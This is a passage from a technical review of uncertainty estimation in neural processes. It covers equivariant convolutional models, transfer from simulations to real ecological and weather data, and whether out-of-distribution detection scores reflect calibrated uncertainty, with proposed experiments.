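It applies to the local variable. The Turing process replaces the fixed prior with one read from memory, but the same derivation still gives the prior votes plus $\eta(x)$ for a given memory, again without the number of training images. Kandemir and colleagues had called this term irreducible before the critiques appeared. They treat it as a legitimate part of model uncertainty, whereas the critics hold that model uncertainty on familiar data must vanish with enough examples.

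The global variable should fix this fault, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the missing distribution over network parameters. In the general framework of the Turing process, the weights have such a distribution, and it should narrow as data accumulates. It is less clear that the classifier in the experiments avoids the fault. Its memory cells vary randomly, and training moves their centres but leaves their variance fixed at 0.1. The prediction formula in the paper's appendix averages over the memory but not over the weights. If the code does the same, nothing in the model forces the "reducible" term to shrink.

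Neither Shen and colleagues nor Jürgens and colleagues list the Turing process among the methods they examine, and Kandemir and colleagues don't report the three terms separately. To test whether the reducible term shrinks on familiar images and stays large on unfamiliar ones as training data grows, one could train the Turing process on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and record each term on both kinds of test image.

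## Whether robustness to added noise carries over to changed tasks and real data

Most of the tests described so far add noise to familiar tasks, such as faulty readings on smooth curves or blurred copies of known photographs. In use, a model also has to handle positions outside its training range, new kinds of function and real measurements. Robustness to noise might help there, because a model that follows its context too closely should do badly on both faulty readings and unfamiliar curves, so fixing this should help with both. Lee and colleagues' bootstrapping, for example, improved scores on heavy-tailed noise and on periodic curves. But added noise leaves the underlying functions as they were in training, so a noise test can't show whether the network depends on something about those functions that will change.

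Few experiments directly test whether robustness to added noise carries over to changed tasks and real data. Even recent work often tests models only on the family of tasks they were trained on. Lara Rangel and Guillas, for example, evaluate on new simulated fields from the same equations used for training.

### Targets outside the training range

An ordinary neural process receives each position as a number, and training constrains its response only inside the training range. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their outputs follow straight lines far outside that range. The variance output may therefore grow or shrink there, depending on slopes the network learned from data inside the range. So moving all four thermometers and the target 100 kilometres down the road can change the forecast completely, even though the readings and spacing are the same.

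A translation equivariant model rules this out. If $\Phi(C)(x)$ is the prediction at $x$ from the context $C$, and $C + \tau$ is the same context with every position moved by $\tau$, then

$$\Phi(C + \tau)(x) = \Phi(C)(x - \tau).$$

Gordon, Bruinsma and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*, built a neural process with this property. It replaces the single summary vector with two functions of position $t$, a density and a signal:

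$$d(t) = \sum_i \psi(t - x_i), \qquad s(t) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,\psi(t - x_i)}{d(t)}.$$

Here $\psi$ is a bump, highest at zero, whose width the model learns. The model evaluates both functions on an evenly spaced grid that covers the context and the targets. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every grid point, then processes them, and the model interpolates the results to get a mean and a standard deviation at each target. Positions enter only as differences, so a common shift cancels. (The grid makes this approximate for features smaller than its spacing.)

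With $\psi(u) = e^{-u^2/2}$, the four thermometers give a density of 0.75 and a signal of 16.3 °C at kilometre 5. If the thermometers and the target location all move by 100 kilometres, the values at kilometre 105 are the same. At kilometre 15 of the original road, the density is practically zero. The total attention weight cannot fall in this way, since attention weights sum to one everywhere. A density near zero also occurs in training wherever the context leaves a wide gap, so the network can learn to make a wide prediction there. This is much closer to a Gaussian process's return to its prior, although the network still has to learn the width from training.

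Gordon and colleagues trained on curves between −2 and 2 and then supplied data from outside that interval. In their plots, the convolutional model continued to fit rough curves and sawtooth waves there, while the attentive model produced no reasonable predictions. They don't report coverage outside the interval, but they do give log-likelihoods for a comparable test on images. The models learned to complete pictures of single, centred digits and then had to complete larger pictures with several digits in various places:

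| Model | Single centred digits | Several digits, off centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive conditional | 1.08 | −0.83 |
| Convolutional | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| Convolutional, larger network | 1.27 | 0.86 |

The attentive model tended to draw an average digit in the middle, regardless of the observed pixels. The larger convolutional network did best on the familiar task but did worse than the smaller one on the changed task. Gordon and colleagues suspect that the larger network's filters reach far enough to detect the image's edges, which lets it learn that digits appear in the centre.

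Bruinsma's thesis *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) reports a larger comparison of 13 models in 60 synthetic experiments, in which convolutional models generalised better overall than attentive and averaging ones. The curves all came from processes that behave the same way at every position, as the convolutional models assume. However, one convolutional model that also predicts correlations between targets did well inside the training range but extrapolated poorly. Bruinsma attributes this to the model's design, which treats an internal quantity as translation equivariant when it can't always be.

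### A change in the functions themselves

Equivariance helps a model handle a task that has moved, but temperatures on a mountain road also vary over shorter distances than on the training roads. Suppose temperatures have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the covariance between positions $d$ kilometres apart is $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, with $\ell = 2.5$ on the training roads and $\ell = 0.5$ in the mountains. The only thermometer gives an exact reading $y$ one kilometre from the target. An ideal model for the training roads predicts $0.92y$ with a standard deviation of 0.38. In the mountains, its typical error is 1.27, or 3.3 times the predicted standard deviation. Equivariance does not reduce this error, which is the same wherever the road lies.

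In *Sim2Real for Environmental Neural Processes*, Scholz, Andersson and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with a convolutional model. They trained it on random curves with $\ell = 0.25$ and tested it on curves with $\ell$ of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, with the noise unchanged. Without adaptation, its log-likelihood in one of these tests was about −4.1.

They also compared two ways of adapting the trained network with a limited number of new curves. One retrains every parameter, while the other, called FiLM, leaves the convolutional filters unchanged and only rescales and shifts their outputs, $\tilde h = \gamma h + \beta$. When the noise level changed but $\ell$ stayed the same, FiLM clearly did better, even with 1,024 new curves. When $\ell$ dropped from 0.25 to 0.05, retraining every parameter did much better.

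So a network can adjust to a new noise level largely with its existing features, but may need new filters for functions that vary on a much finer scale. This is evidence against using noise tests in place of tests on new functions. The evidence is indirect because it concerns how easily a network adapts rather than how well it performs without adaptation.

### From simulated to real predators and prey

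The best-known test on real data is the predator-prey test introduced earlier. Models train on Lotka–Volterra simulations and then receive part of the Hudson's Bay hare and lynx record as context.

Gordon and colleagues judged from a plot that their convolutional model interpolated the real record accurately. The log-likelihoods that Venkataramanan and Denzler published in 2025 are much less reassuring. The rightmost column is an estimate, explained below.

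| Model | Simulated data | Real data | Typical real error, in predicted standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent neural process | 1.382 | −5.287 | 3.8 |
| Convolutional, with latent variable | 1.608 | −5.192 | 3.8 |
| Attentive neural process | 1.590 | −5.003 | 3.8 |
| Doubly stochastic (a second latent variable for each target) | 1.507 | −4.897 | 3.7 |
| Distance-informed Neural Process | 1.712 | −2.967 | 3.2 |

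Venkataramanan and Denzler don't specify whether their scores are averages per target or sums over all targets, which affects what these falls mean. The scores are probably averages, because they report 0.480 for the latent neural process on smooth random curves, close to the 0.420 per target that Lee and colleagues found.

Let $r$ be the typical (root-mean-square) error divided by the predicted standard deviation. By the log-likelihood formula given earlier, these errors lower the average score of normal predictions by $r^2/2$. If a model is calibrated on simulations, so that $r = 1$, and predicts the same standard deviations on real data with the same scaling, a fall of $\Delta$ in its score implies $r = \sqrt{1 + 2\Delta}$. The latent neural process's score falls by 6.67, which gives $r = 3.8$. If the errors are normally distributed, its 95% intervals would contain only about 40% of the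 real values. Even if the model doubled its predicted standard deviations on the real record, $r$ would still have to be 3.6 to produce the same score.

The estimate is much more sensitive to how the score was computed. If the score is a sum over the two species at each time, $r$ is 2.8 and the intervals contain just over half of the values. If it were a sum over 50 targets, the number used in training, $r$ would be 1.1 and the coverage about 92%, which would be a mild problem. A different pattern of errors could also produce the same average. If one value in ten missed by 11.6 standard deviations and the rest were calibrated, the score would fall as much as it would with errors of 3.8 standard deviations throughout.

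If the scores are averages per target, most of the drop comes from intervals that are too narrow. Multiplying all the latent model's standard deviations by 3.8 would raise its score on real data from −5.29 to about 0.05 without changing any predicted mean. Larger prediction errors account for only about 1.3 of the 6.7 units lost.

The Distance-informed Neural Process, which is designed to keep distances between inputs meaningful, scores 2.3 units higher in log-likelihood than the latent neural process on the real record, compared with 0.3 units higher on simulations. The gain on the real record is large, but reliability improves only modestly, since its 95% intervals have about 46% coverage by the same calculation. It is also unclear why distance awareness would help here, because the simulator is wrong about how populations change over time, and that error can't be detected from the distance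 between two years.

In Bruinsma's version of the experiment, the models ranked differently on simulated and real data. A fully convolutional model that predicts correlations between targets was one of the two best on simulations, but two attentive models matched it on the real record. Bruinsma attributes this mainly to the mismatch between simulator and reality, and partly to the attentive models' wider predictions, which protected them from overconfidence. The thesis suggests recalibrating a model on a small part of the real data, as in the multiplication by 3.8 above. But the real record covers only one pair of animal populations, which leaves little data for recalibration, and a factor that suits one part of the record may not suit the rest.

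The ranking of models also depends on what they have to predict. *Practical Equivariances via Relational Conditional Neural Processes* (2023) tested models on interpolation, forecasting and reconstruction with the same simulator, and the best model varied with the task.

### From weather simulations to weather stations

Scholz and colleagues used weather data, which are far more plentiful than the single record of hares and lynx. They trained a convolutional model on ERA5, a reanalysis that combines a physical weather model with past observations to fill in a regular grid. They then had the model interpolate air temperature between German weather stations and tested it at 53 stations from which it had never received data.

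Without further training, the model was overconfident around the stations. ERA5 smooths out local effects such as a passing cloud, and its grid points are more than 20 kilometres apart, whereas the closest stations are about 4 kilometres apart. No training target had been closer to a context point than the grid spacing, so training had never penalised wrong predictions at shorter distances. The maps of predicted temperature show smears around individual stations that make no physical sense.

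Scholz and colleagues then continued training on real measurements. The result depended more on how many stations they had than on how long a period the measurements covered:

- With 500 stations, 16 moments in time were enough to beat the model trained on ERA5 alone.
- With 100 stations, the improvement was slight and required about 400 moments.
- With 20 stations, there was no improvement even with 10,000 moments, presumably because stations so far apart contain little information about short distances.

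After training with 500 stations, the model was less certain on average. Its uncertainty rose where nearby stations disagreed and fell over wide areas where they agreed. The smears became weaker but didn't disappear. A model should respond to a faulty thermometer in the same way, and this one learned that response from real measurements without artificial noise. However, Scholz and colleagues trained only one model per setting, and they showed this behaviour on maps but didn't measure coverage.

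In *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes*, Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead of the data source. They trained models to fill in missing temperatures at stations in Africa and Europe, then had the models forecast temperatures in later time windows. The standard transformer neural process, which uses many layers of attention, scored −1.70 on filling in and −2.57 on forecasting. The much simpler conditional neural process scored −2.24 and −2.39, so it was clearly worse at filling in but better at forecasting. Mortimer and colleagues think underfitting probably helped it. A model that fits its training task loosely also tends to make wider predictions, which is the advantage Bruinsma saw in the attentive models on the hare and lynx record.

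The transformer regained its lead when Mortimer and colleagues scored the targets one at a time, adding each true value to the context before predicting the next. Its forecasting score was then −1.75, against −2.31 for the conditional model. This is a fair score for a joint forecast of many temperatures, but the later predictions benefit from actual temperatures in the forecast window. Someone who needs a single forecast before any of those temperatures are known still gets the overconfident one.

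### Tasks that change during use

A task can also change while the observations are coming in, for example when a cold front reaches the road between one reading and the next. Mortimer and colleagues simulated this with a Gaussian process that amounts to a blend of two independent random curves, $f_1$ with kernel $k_1$ and $f_2$ with kernel $k_2$. When the $t$-th reading arrives, the value at position $x$ is

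$$f(x, t) = \big(1 - \omega(t)\big)\, f_1(x) + \omega(t)\, f_2(x), \qquad \omega(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau}}.$$

They set $t_0 = 20$, so the two curves have equal weight at the 20th reading, and varied $\tau$ to make the change abrupt or gradual. With $\tau = 10$, $\omega$ rises from 0.13 at the first reading to 0.95 at about the 49th. With a very small $\tau$, $\omega$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the 20th reading, so the old readings carry no information about the new curve.

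The models had trained only on curves that do not change over time, so nothing in training taught them to give old readings less weight. Suppose a target has four old readings of 14 °C and one new reading of 20 °C nearby, and thermometer noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A model that treats all five as readings of the same temperature predicts 15.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.22 °C. If the temperature is now 20 °C, that prediction is wrong by more than 20 standard deviations.

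Averaged over 4,096 simulated streams, the log-likelihood of every transformer model dropped during the change and recovered as readings accumulated. The drop was deeper when the change was abrupt, and scores began to recover before gradual changes were complete. The incremental transformers, which process each new reading without revising their encodings of earlier ones, dropped slightly further than the standard transformer. One of them, trained to predict every reading from those before it, eventually scored higher than the standard model. The conditional neural process adapted quickly but remained much less accurate.

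The recovery is encouraging, but $k_1$ and $k_2$ came from the same family and differed only in randomly drawn settings. Training had therefore covered both kinds of curve, and only the switch between them was new. A change to a kind of curve not seen in training would be harder, because new readings alone might not bring the score back. The drop matters most for a user who needs to be warned of the change, and a log-likelihood plot doesn't show how many readings the intervals need to regain their coverage. Training on simulated drift, as in Drift-Resilient TabPFN, could shorten this recovery by rewarding a network for discounting old readings.

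### Ranking the same models on noise and on real data

Venkataramanan and Denzler's results allow a rough check of whether noise tests predict performance on real data, because five of their models have scores for both the hare and lynx record and random curves with noise. Each model gets a rank in both tests. With $n$ models and a difference of $\delta_i$ between the two ranks of model $i$, the rank correlation is

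$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Ranking the models by their scores under 15% noise and by their scores on the real record gives $\rho = 0.7$. At 5% and 10% noise, it is 0.9. This looks like good support for noise tests, but a model that is better at everything would score well in both even if neither test measured robustness. The loss in each test is more informative:

| Model | Loss from 15% noise | Loss from real data |
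| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent neural process | 0.116 | 6.669 |
| Convolutional, with latent variable | 0.130 | 6.800 |
| Attentive neural process | 0.093 | 6.593 |
| Doubly stochastic | 0.106 | 6.404 |
| Distance-informed Neural Process | 0.174 | 4.679 |

For the losses, $\rho$ is −0.1. The Distance-informed Neural Process lost the most from noise and the least from real data. All five models also had a lower regression calibration error with 15% noise than without it, so the noise test did not strain their calibration.

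Five models are too few to settle this, because random rankings would give a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The two columns also come from separately trained networks, one set trained on random curves and the other on simulated populations, so they compare designs rather than individual trained models.

Rankings may carry over better when the training tasks are broad. Mortimer and colleagues trained five models on varied artificial tables and tested them on four real datasets. The conditional neural process came last on the artificial tables and all four real datasets, while the incremental transformer trained on every reading came first on the artificial tables and three of the real datasets. The artificial tables had no added corruption, however, so this result doesn't show whether rankings from noise tests also carry over to real data.

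A better experiment would train a dozen or more models on one simulator, freeze them, and test each on new simulations with added noise, simulations outside the training range, simulations with changed equations, and real records. With 13 models, as in Bruinsma's comparison, a correlation of 0.5 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. The experiment would need several simulators with several real datasets each, because a model can do well on one record by luck. It would also need to rank the models separately for interpolation and forecasting.

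The rankings should use the loss relative to clean simulations and the error in interval coverage, alongside the raw score. They should also include a second version of each model, with its standard deviations multiplied by a factor fitted to a small, separate part of the real data. If this correction changes the models' order on real data, the original order partly reflected how wide their predictions were. The correlation with the noise ranking should then be computed separately for each kind of shift, because noise tests might predict how models handle real measurement errors but not how they handle new functions.

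## Whether a good out-of-distribution detection score shows reliable uncertainty

Designers of neural processes often present a high AUROC or AUPR as evidence that their model's uncertainty is reliable, perhaps because real records such as the hare and lynx counts are scarce and a detection test needs only inputs from another source, not correct answers. Critics reply that detection and calibration are different abilities. A model can detect foreign inputs by giving them higher uncertainty than familiar ones, but someone who acts on its 80% confidence needs it to be right about 80% of the time.

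### Why designers rely on detection

Calibration scores don't apply to photographs of classes the model wasn't trained on, but we can still check whether it is less certain about them than about familiar photographs. If it isn't, that is an important failure, even if its expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar data is low.

Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024) build a detector on this reasoning in *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*. They take features from an intermediate layer of a trained classifier and fit one Gaussian process per class to predict the classifier's raw score. In their illustration, the prediction for a familiar image is near 10 with a small variance. For an unfamiliar image, the prediction falls towards the prior mean of 0 and the variance grows. The detector flags an image if its predictive distribution has a large KL divergence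 from those of familiar images. The threshold can be set without unfamiliar examples.

But good detection doesn't show that the variance is right. Suppose familiar images get $\mathcal{N}(10, 1)$ and a foreign one gets $\mathcal{N}(0, 25)$, which gives a divergence of 60. If the foreign image's variance had stayed at 1, the divergence would still be 50, and the detector would flag the image without any increase in uncertainty.

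In the neural process results described earlier, better detection goes with better calibration only some of the time. In Venkataramanan and Denzler's comparison of five ways to regularize the encoder, the five ranked in the same order by ECE as by AUPR, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But removing their model's local latent variable quadrupled the ECE and left the AUPR unchanged. The evidential neural process that Kandemir and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 had a perfect AUROC but an ECE of 0.397, so a model can detect out-of-distribution data well and still be poorly calibrated.

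### Exact Bayesian inference and the prior

A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. Many researchers assume that weight settings which agree on the training data will disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, so the disagreement can be used to detect those inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even exact inference produces this disagreement only under some priors over functions.

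Their simplest case has two possible functions that differ at every input. In the road example, suppose the temperature is either 15 °C everywhere or 20 °C everywhere, and thermometer errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Four readings of 15 °C favour the first function by 200 units of log-likelihood. Given the prior, it is then correct to have almost no model uncertainty at kilometre 500, even though nobody has taken a reading there.

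In a Gaussian process, the posterior variance at a target $x_*$ is the prior variance $k(x_*, x_*)$ minus a weighted sum of the covariances between the target and the training inputs. D'Angelo and Henning point out that with the radial basis function kernel, the prior variance is constant and the sum resembles a smoothed count of the training points near $x_*$. Uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, which makes it well suited to detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

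This link doesn't hold for other kernels. An infinitely wide network with random weights is also a Gaussian process, and its activation function determines the kernel. For the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, D'Angelo and Henning found that the prior variance depends on the input and that the covariance doesn't behave like a measure of distance. They also consider a periodic kernel, for functions that repeat.

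A single reading at $x = 1$ with a noise variance of 0.25 shows the difference. The variance at any other $x$ is $k(x,x) - k(x,1)^2/(k(1,1) + 0.25)$. For a one-layer ReLU network with no bias terms and a weight variance of 2, the kernel at positive inputs is $2xx'$.

| Kernel | Variance at $x = 1$ (the reading) | At $x = 0.1$ | At $x = 10$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radial basis function, lengthscale 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
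| ReLU network | 0.22 | 0.002 | 22 |
| Periodic, period 3 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The ReLU network's uncertainty grows with distance from zero rather than from the reading, so it is far lower at 0.1, where the network has no data, than at the reading. The periodic process has the same uncertainty at 10 as at 1 because the two positions are three periods apart.

D'Angelo and Henning saw the same problem with images. They applied exact inference for an infinitely wide ReLU network to pairs of handwritten digits, and one familiar test digit had much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing. They had picked the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain clothing, so the result shows that such cases exist but not that they are common. On small problems, networks of ordinary width behaved like the infinitely wide ones. In an earlier workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically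 good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) reported that Bayesian networks often detect out-of-distribution data only marginally better than networks that don't represent model uncertainty.

A prior that improves predictions can make detection worse. On periodic data, the periodic kernel had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the radial basis function kernel, though both figures varied a lot. But its uncertainty did not show where the data were. If the function does repeat, low uncertainty far from the data is justified, and a detection test would penalise a model whose intervals are right.

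A model with a suitable prior could still detect out-of-distribution data well. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine activations come close to the radial basis function kernel, and a designer can choose such an architecture. They also warn that the resemblance to data density probably deteriorates badly as the number of input dimensions grows, and photographs have thousands of dimensions.

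### A prior learned from tasks

The user of a neural process doesn't choose a kernel, because the training tasks act as the prior. D'Angelo and Henning didn't study neural processes, but their argument has consequences for these models.

Inside the training range, the training tasks determine whether uncertainty should grow with distance from the context. For example, an ideal neural process trained on periodic curves would be confident there even several periods away from its last context point. The tasks don't determine how uncertainty should behave outside that range. D'Angelo and Henning describe a similar limit in methods that give a network a chosen prior over functions, which work only on a set of inputs that the user specifies in advance.

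In classification, every training image belongs to a known class, so the learned prior gives no probability to "none of these". Bayes' rule therefore gives no reason to expect high entropy on an image outside those classes, such as a house number. The Distance-informed Neural Process had nearly maximal entropy on the house numbers in SVHN, but that result came from its architecture and training and may not recur on other out-of-distribution datasets.

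### Uncertainty about the label

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to almost every detector that uses a classifier trained on known classes. Entropy measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label fits, but detection requires knowing whether any of them fits. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues used label uncertainty to separate these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

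Better calibration can lower a detection score. Suppose 20 of 100 familiar images are ambiguous, and a calibrated classifier gives them 50% for each of two classes, an entropy of 0.69. The other 80 have an entropy near 0, and every foreign image has an entropy of 0.5. The AUROC for detecting foreign images by their higher entropy is 0.8, because they score above only 80 of the 100 familiar images. A classifier that wrongly puts 98% on one class for the ambiguous images gives them an entropy of 0.1, which raises the AUROC to 1.0.

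*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tested nine detectors on 13 network architectures. It found that recent detectors had improved on older benchmarks by no longer flagging misclassified in-distribution images, not by catching more out-of-distribution ones. When the task was to flag the classifier's mistakes, the newer detectors lost their advantage over the classifier's top-class probability.

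Model uncertainty has a different weakness, since it can become worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as training data grows. When Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian final layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, adding training data reduced its model uncertainty, as it should on familiar images, but made detection of out-of-distribution images worse. This result also depends on the prior. In a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel, adding photographs of trucks does not change the variance far from all trucks.

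Detection based on feature distance can still fail, however. Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used the distance between features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because of feature collapse. Training had never required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat.

### Near and far foreign images

How informative a detection score is depends on which out-of-distribution images the benchmark contains. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sorts these image sets into near and far. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The far sets are SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and scenes, which also differ from CIFAR-10 in low-level statistics. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same parent collection, so a detector can't rely on differences in how the images were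 collected to tell them apart.

The table gives average AUROCs in percent for four of their detectors. ASH simplifies the activations in a late layer of the network before scoring an image.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-class probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 88.1 | 91.0 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
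| Distance to nearest training features | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

On ImageNet, detection with ASH looks nearly solved for far images but mediocre for near ones, so a paper that reports only far sets can be very misleading. The near and far labels are also an imperfect guide to difficulty. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the top-class probability scored slightly lower on the far sets (77.8) than on the near ones (80.3).

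Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by one fitted number to correct its confidence on familiar data. It can substantially alter calibration, but it changed the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by less than half a point. Among methods that leave training unchanged, the best near-out-of-distribution score on CIFAR-10 came from measuring the distance to the nearest training features, which involves no probabilities to calibrate.

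Even near sets may be too easy for some uses. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) argues that they give too little assurance where out-of-distribution inputs overlap heavily with in-distribution data. It proposes "adjacent" sets with as much of this overlap as possible, for example the same face with a different expression.

Mistakes in building a hard test can also distort the score. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a document benchmark on which a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The class meant to be out-of-distribution had been part of the training data. After retraining without that class, the AUROC was 0.911. An audit of 24 standard dataset pairs found no such leak, so this problem is more of a concern for custom splits than for pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Overlap between labels is a more common fault. Yang and colleagues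 point to an earlier benchmark that counts "pastry dough" as out-of-distribution even though "dough" is an ImageNet class.

### Features that have seen the classes before

Pretraining makes it even harder to tell what a detection score measures. The Multimodal Neural Process, for example, relies on ImageNet features. All 200 TinyImageNet classes come from ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues looked for training images unrelated to CIFAR among the other 800 ImageNet classes, and had to remove 203 classes that were related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. A network pretrained on ImageNet has therefore been trained on labeled images of many of the "unknown" objects.

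Using such features is reasonable. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes because it generally improves detection, although even a very large pretrained network left more than 5% error that no detector using its features could remove. But the neural process should not be credited with the result if a plain nearest-neighbour distance on the same features detects CIFAR-100 equally well. In that case, we learn little from the score about the neural process's uncertainty.

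### Tolerating noise and noticing foreign data

To cope with noise, a network must ignore small changes in its input, yet to detect foreign data it must notice them. Researchers also disagree about which side of the line a corrupted photograph belongs on. Yang and colleagues distinguish the detection of new classes from the detection of failures, while Li and colleagues start from the broadest definition, any input from a different distribution:

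| What counts as out-of-distribution | Blurred cat, classified correctly | Blurred cat, misclassified | House number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new class | No | No | Yes |
| A wrong prediction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any change of distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum detection follows the new-class definition. It adds corrupted, restyled and re-collected ImageNet photographs to the familiar data, and all current methods performed much worse in this setting. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) applies the same idea to medical images, with 14 datasets that range from shifted but still familiar to near and far out-of-distribution.

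Most detectors react more to changes in how a known object looks than to new objects, which makes them poorly suited to testing uncertainty. Yang and colleagues compared drawings and other renditions of known objects with ordinary photographs of new objects, matched for their distance from the training images, and found that recent detectors flagged the renditions more readily. Zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged, but two of the detectors scored the image as much more out-of-distribution. The detectors responded strongly to changes in style and quality even with random, untrained networks, so such a response doesn't prove that a model's uncertainty reflects what it has learned.

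Training can make the conflict worse. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be maximally uncertain on a collection of foreign images. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the near AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.0 to 94.8 and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.4 points. Li and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same foreign images, but they also tested on shifted photographs of known classes and found that accuracy on these fell by more than 10%. A benchmark whose familiar images are all clean would not reveal this drop.

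However, training for robustness to corruption can also improve out-of-distribution detection. AugMix, which trains on randomly distorted and blended copies of each image, is meant to improve robustness to corruption. On ImageNet, it also raised the AUROC of the detection method ASH on near-out-of-distribution data from 78.2 to 82.2. This may be because learning which changes to ignore makes a network more sensitive to those that matter.

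But entropy alone can't serve both purposes at high noise levels, just as it couldn't separate the smudged digit from the letter B. A cat photograph too corrupted to recognize should get the same maximal entropy as a house number. Someone who wants to repair the camera after seeing the corrupted photograph, but add a class after seeing the house number, needs a second output, such as a distance in features that don't change much under noise.

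### Calibration fitted on clean data

The August 2026 study of satellite image encoders by Lehmann and colleagues shows that calibration can fail badly under shift. They fitted a temperature for each classifier on 400 clean images and then added simulated cloud to the test images. At cloud severity 3, the average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose encoders.

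Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clean images, and the raw scores of its top two classes differ by 3, which gives 95% confidence. Confidence matches accuracy, so the fitted temperature is 1. If cloud reduces accuracy to 60% but barely changes the scores, the temperature must be 7.4 for confidence to match accuracy. That temperature would also lower confidence on clean images to 60%, so no single temperature works for both clean and cloudy images.

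The Gaussian process layer mentioned earlier roughly halved the signed error at high cloud severity but tripled the ECE on clean images. A layer that was less confident about every image would produce much the same pattern. The layer also used a linear kernel, because a distance-based one gave unstable fits, so the improvement isn't evidence that uncertainty returned to a prior far from the data.

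Lehmann and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is features that change too little when the input is corrupted. On a similarity scale where 1 means that corruption left the arrangement of the features unchanged, the satellite encoders averaged 0.82 and those trained on ordinary photographs averaged 0.61. But the satellite encoders lost just as much useful information, and about 14% of their test images had strongly displaced features and a confident wrong answer, compared with 6% for the others. The final layer can't lower its confidence in response to a change that doesn't show up in the features. The link between stable features and overconfidence is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

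Under heavy corruption, users also couldn't rely on the classifiers' confidence to identify likely errors, because withholding the least confident tenth of the predictions no longer improved accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for shift in the features instead, but they didn't test detection and leave open whether detecting shift would improve calibration.

### Measurements that would decide the matter

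Papers usually measure calibration on one set of images and detection on another. To test whether the two are correlated, researchers should measure both on the same shifted inputs. At each severity, they would corrupt the familiar and foreign images in the same way, so that models can't tell them apart by image quality. They would then record the signed calibration error on the familiar images and the AUROC between the two sets. If a good detection score does show reliable uncertainty, models with a higher AUROC should have a calibration error closer to zero under shift, even among models with similar clean accuracy. With 16 models, a rank correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

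Comparing a neural process with other detectors requires features trained only on the known classes and two controls, a nearest-neighbour distance on those features and a network with random weights. If the neural process detects out-of-distribution inputs no better than these controls, there is no reason to credit its uncertainty for the score.

A detector might also improve calibration, even though good detection isn't evidence of good calibration. One could make the temperature depend on the detection score, fit that relationship on images with blur and fog, and test it on images with sensor noise. If this lowered ECE on the noisy images without the harm to clean-image performance that the Gaussian process layer caused, designers would have a much stronger argument than an AUROC gives them.

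For regression, researchers can test the role of the prior directly by training one neural process on simulated smooth curves and another on simulated periodic curves with a short period. Context points would lie between −2 and 2, and targets between −10 and 10. The ideal smooth model would widen its intervals away from the context, while the ideal periodic model would hardly widen them. Both models' 95% intervals should cover 95% of targets at every distance, but their variances would give very different AUROCs for telling distant targets from near ones. If real neural processes matched this pattern, it would show that reliable uncertainty doesn't require good detection.

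No set of out-of-distribution test datasets covers every input a model could receive. D'Angelo and Henning propose sampling inputs about which the model is certain and checking whether they resemble the training data. For a digit classifier, a few hundred such samples could reveal shapes that the model classifies confidently but that no benchmark contains.
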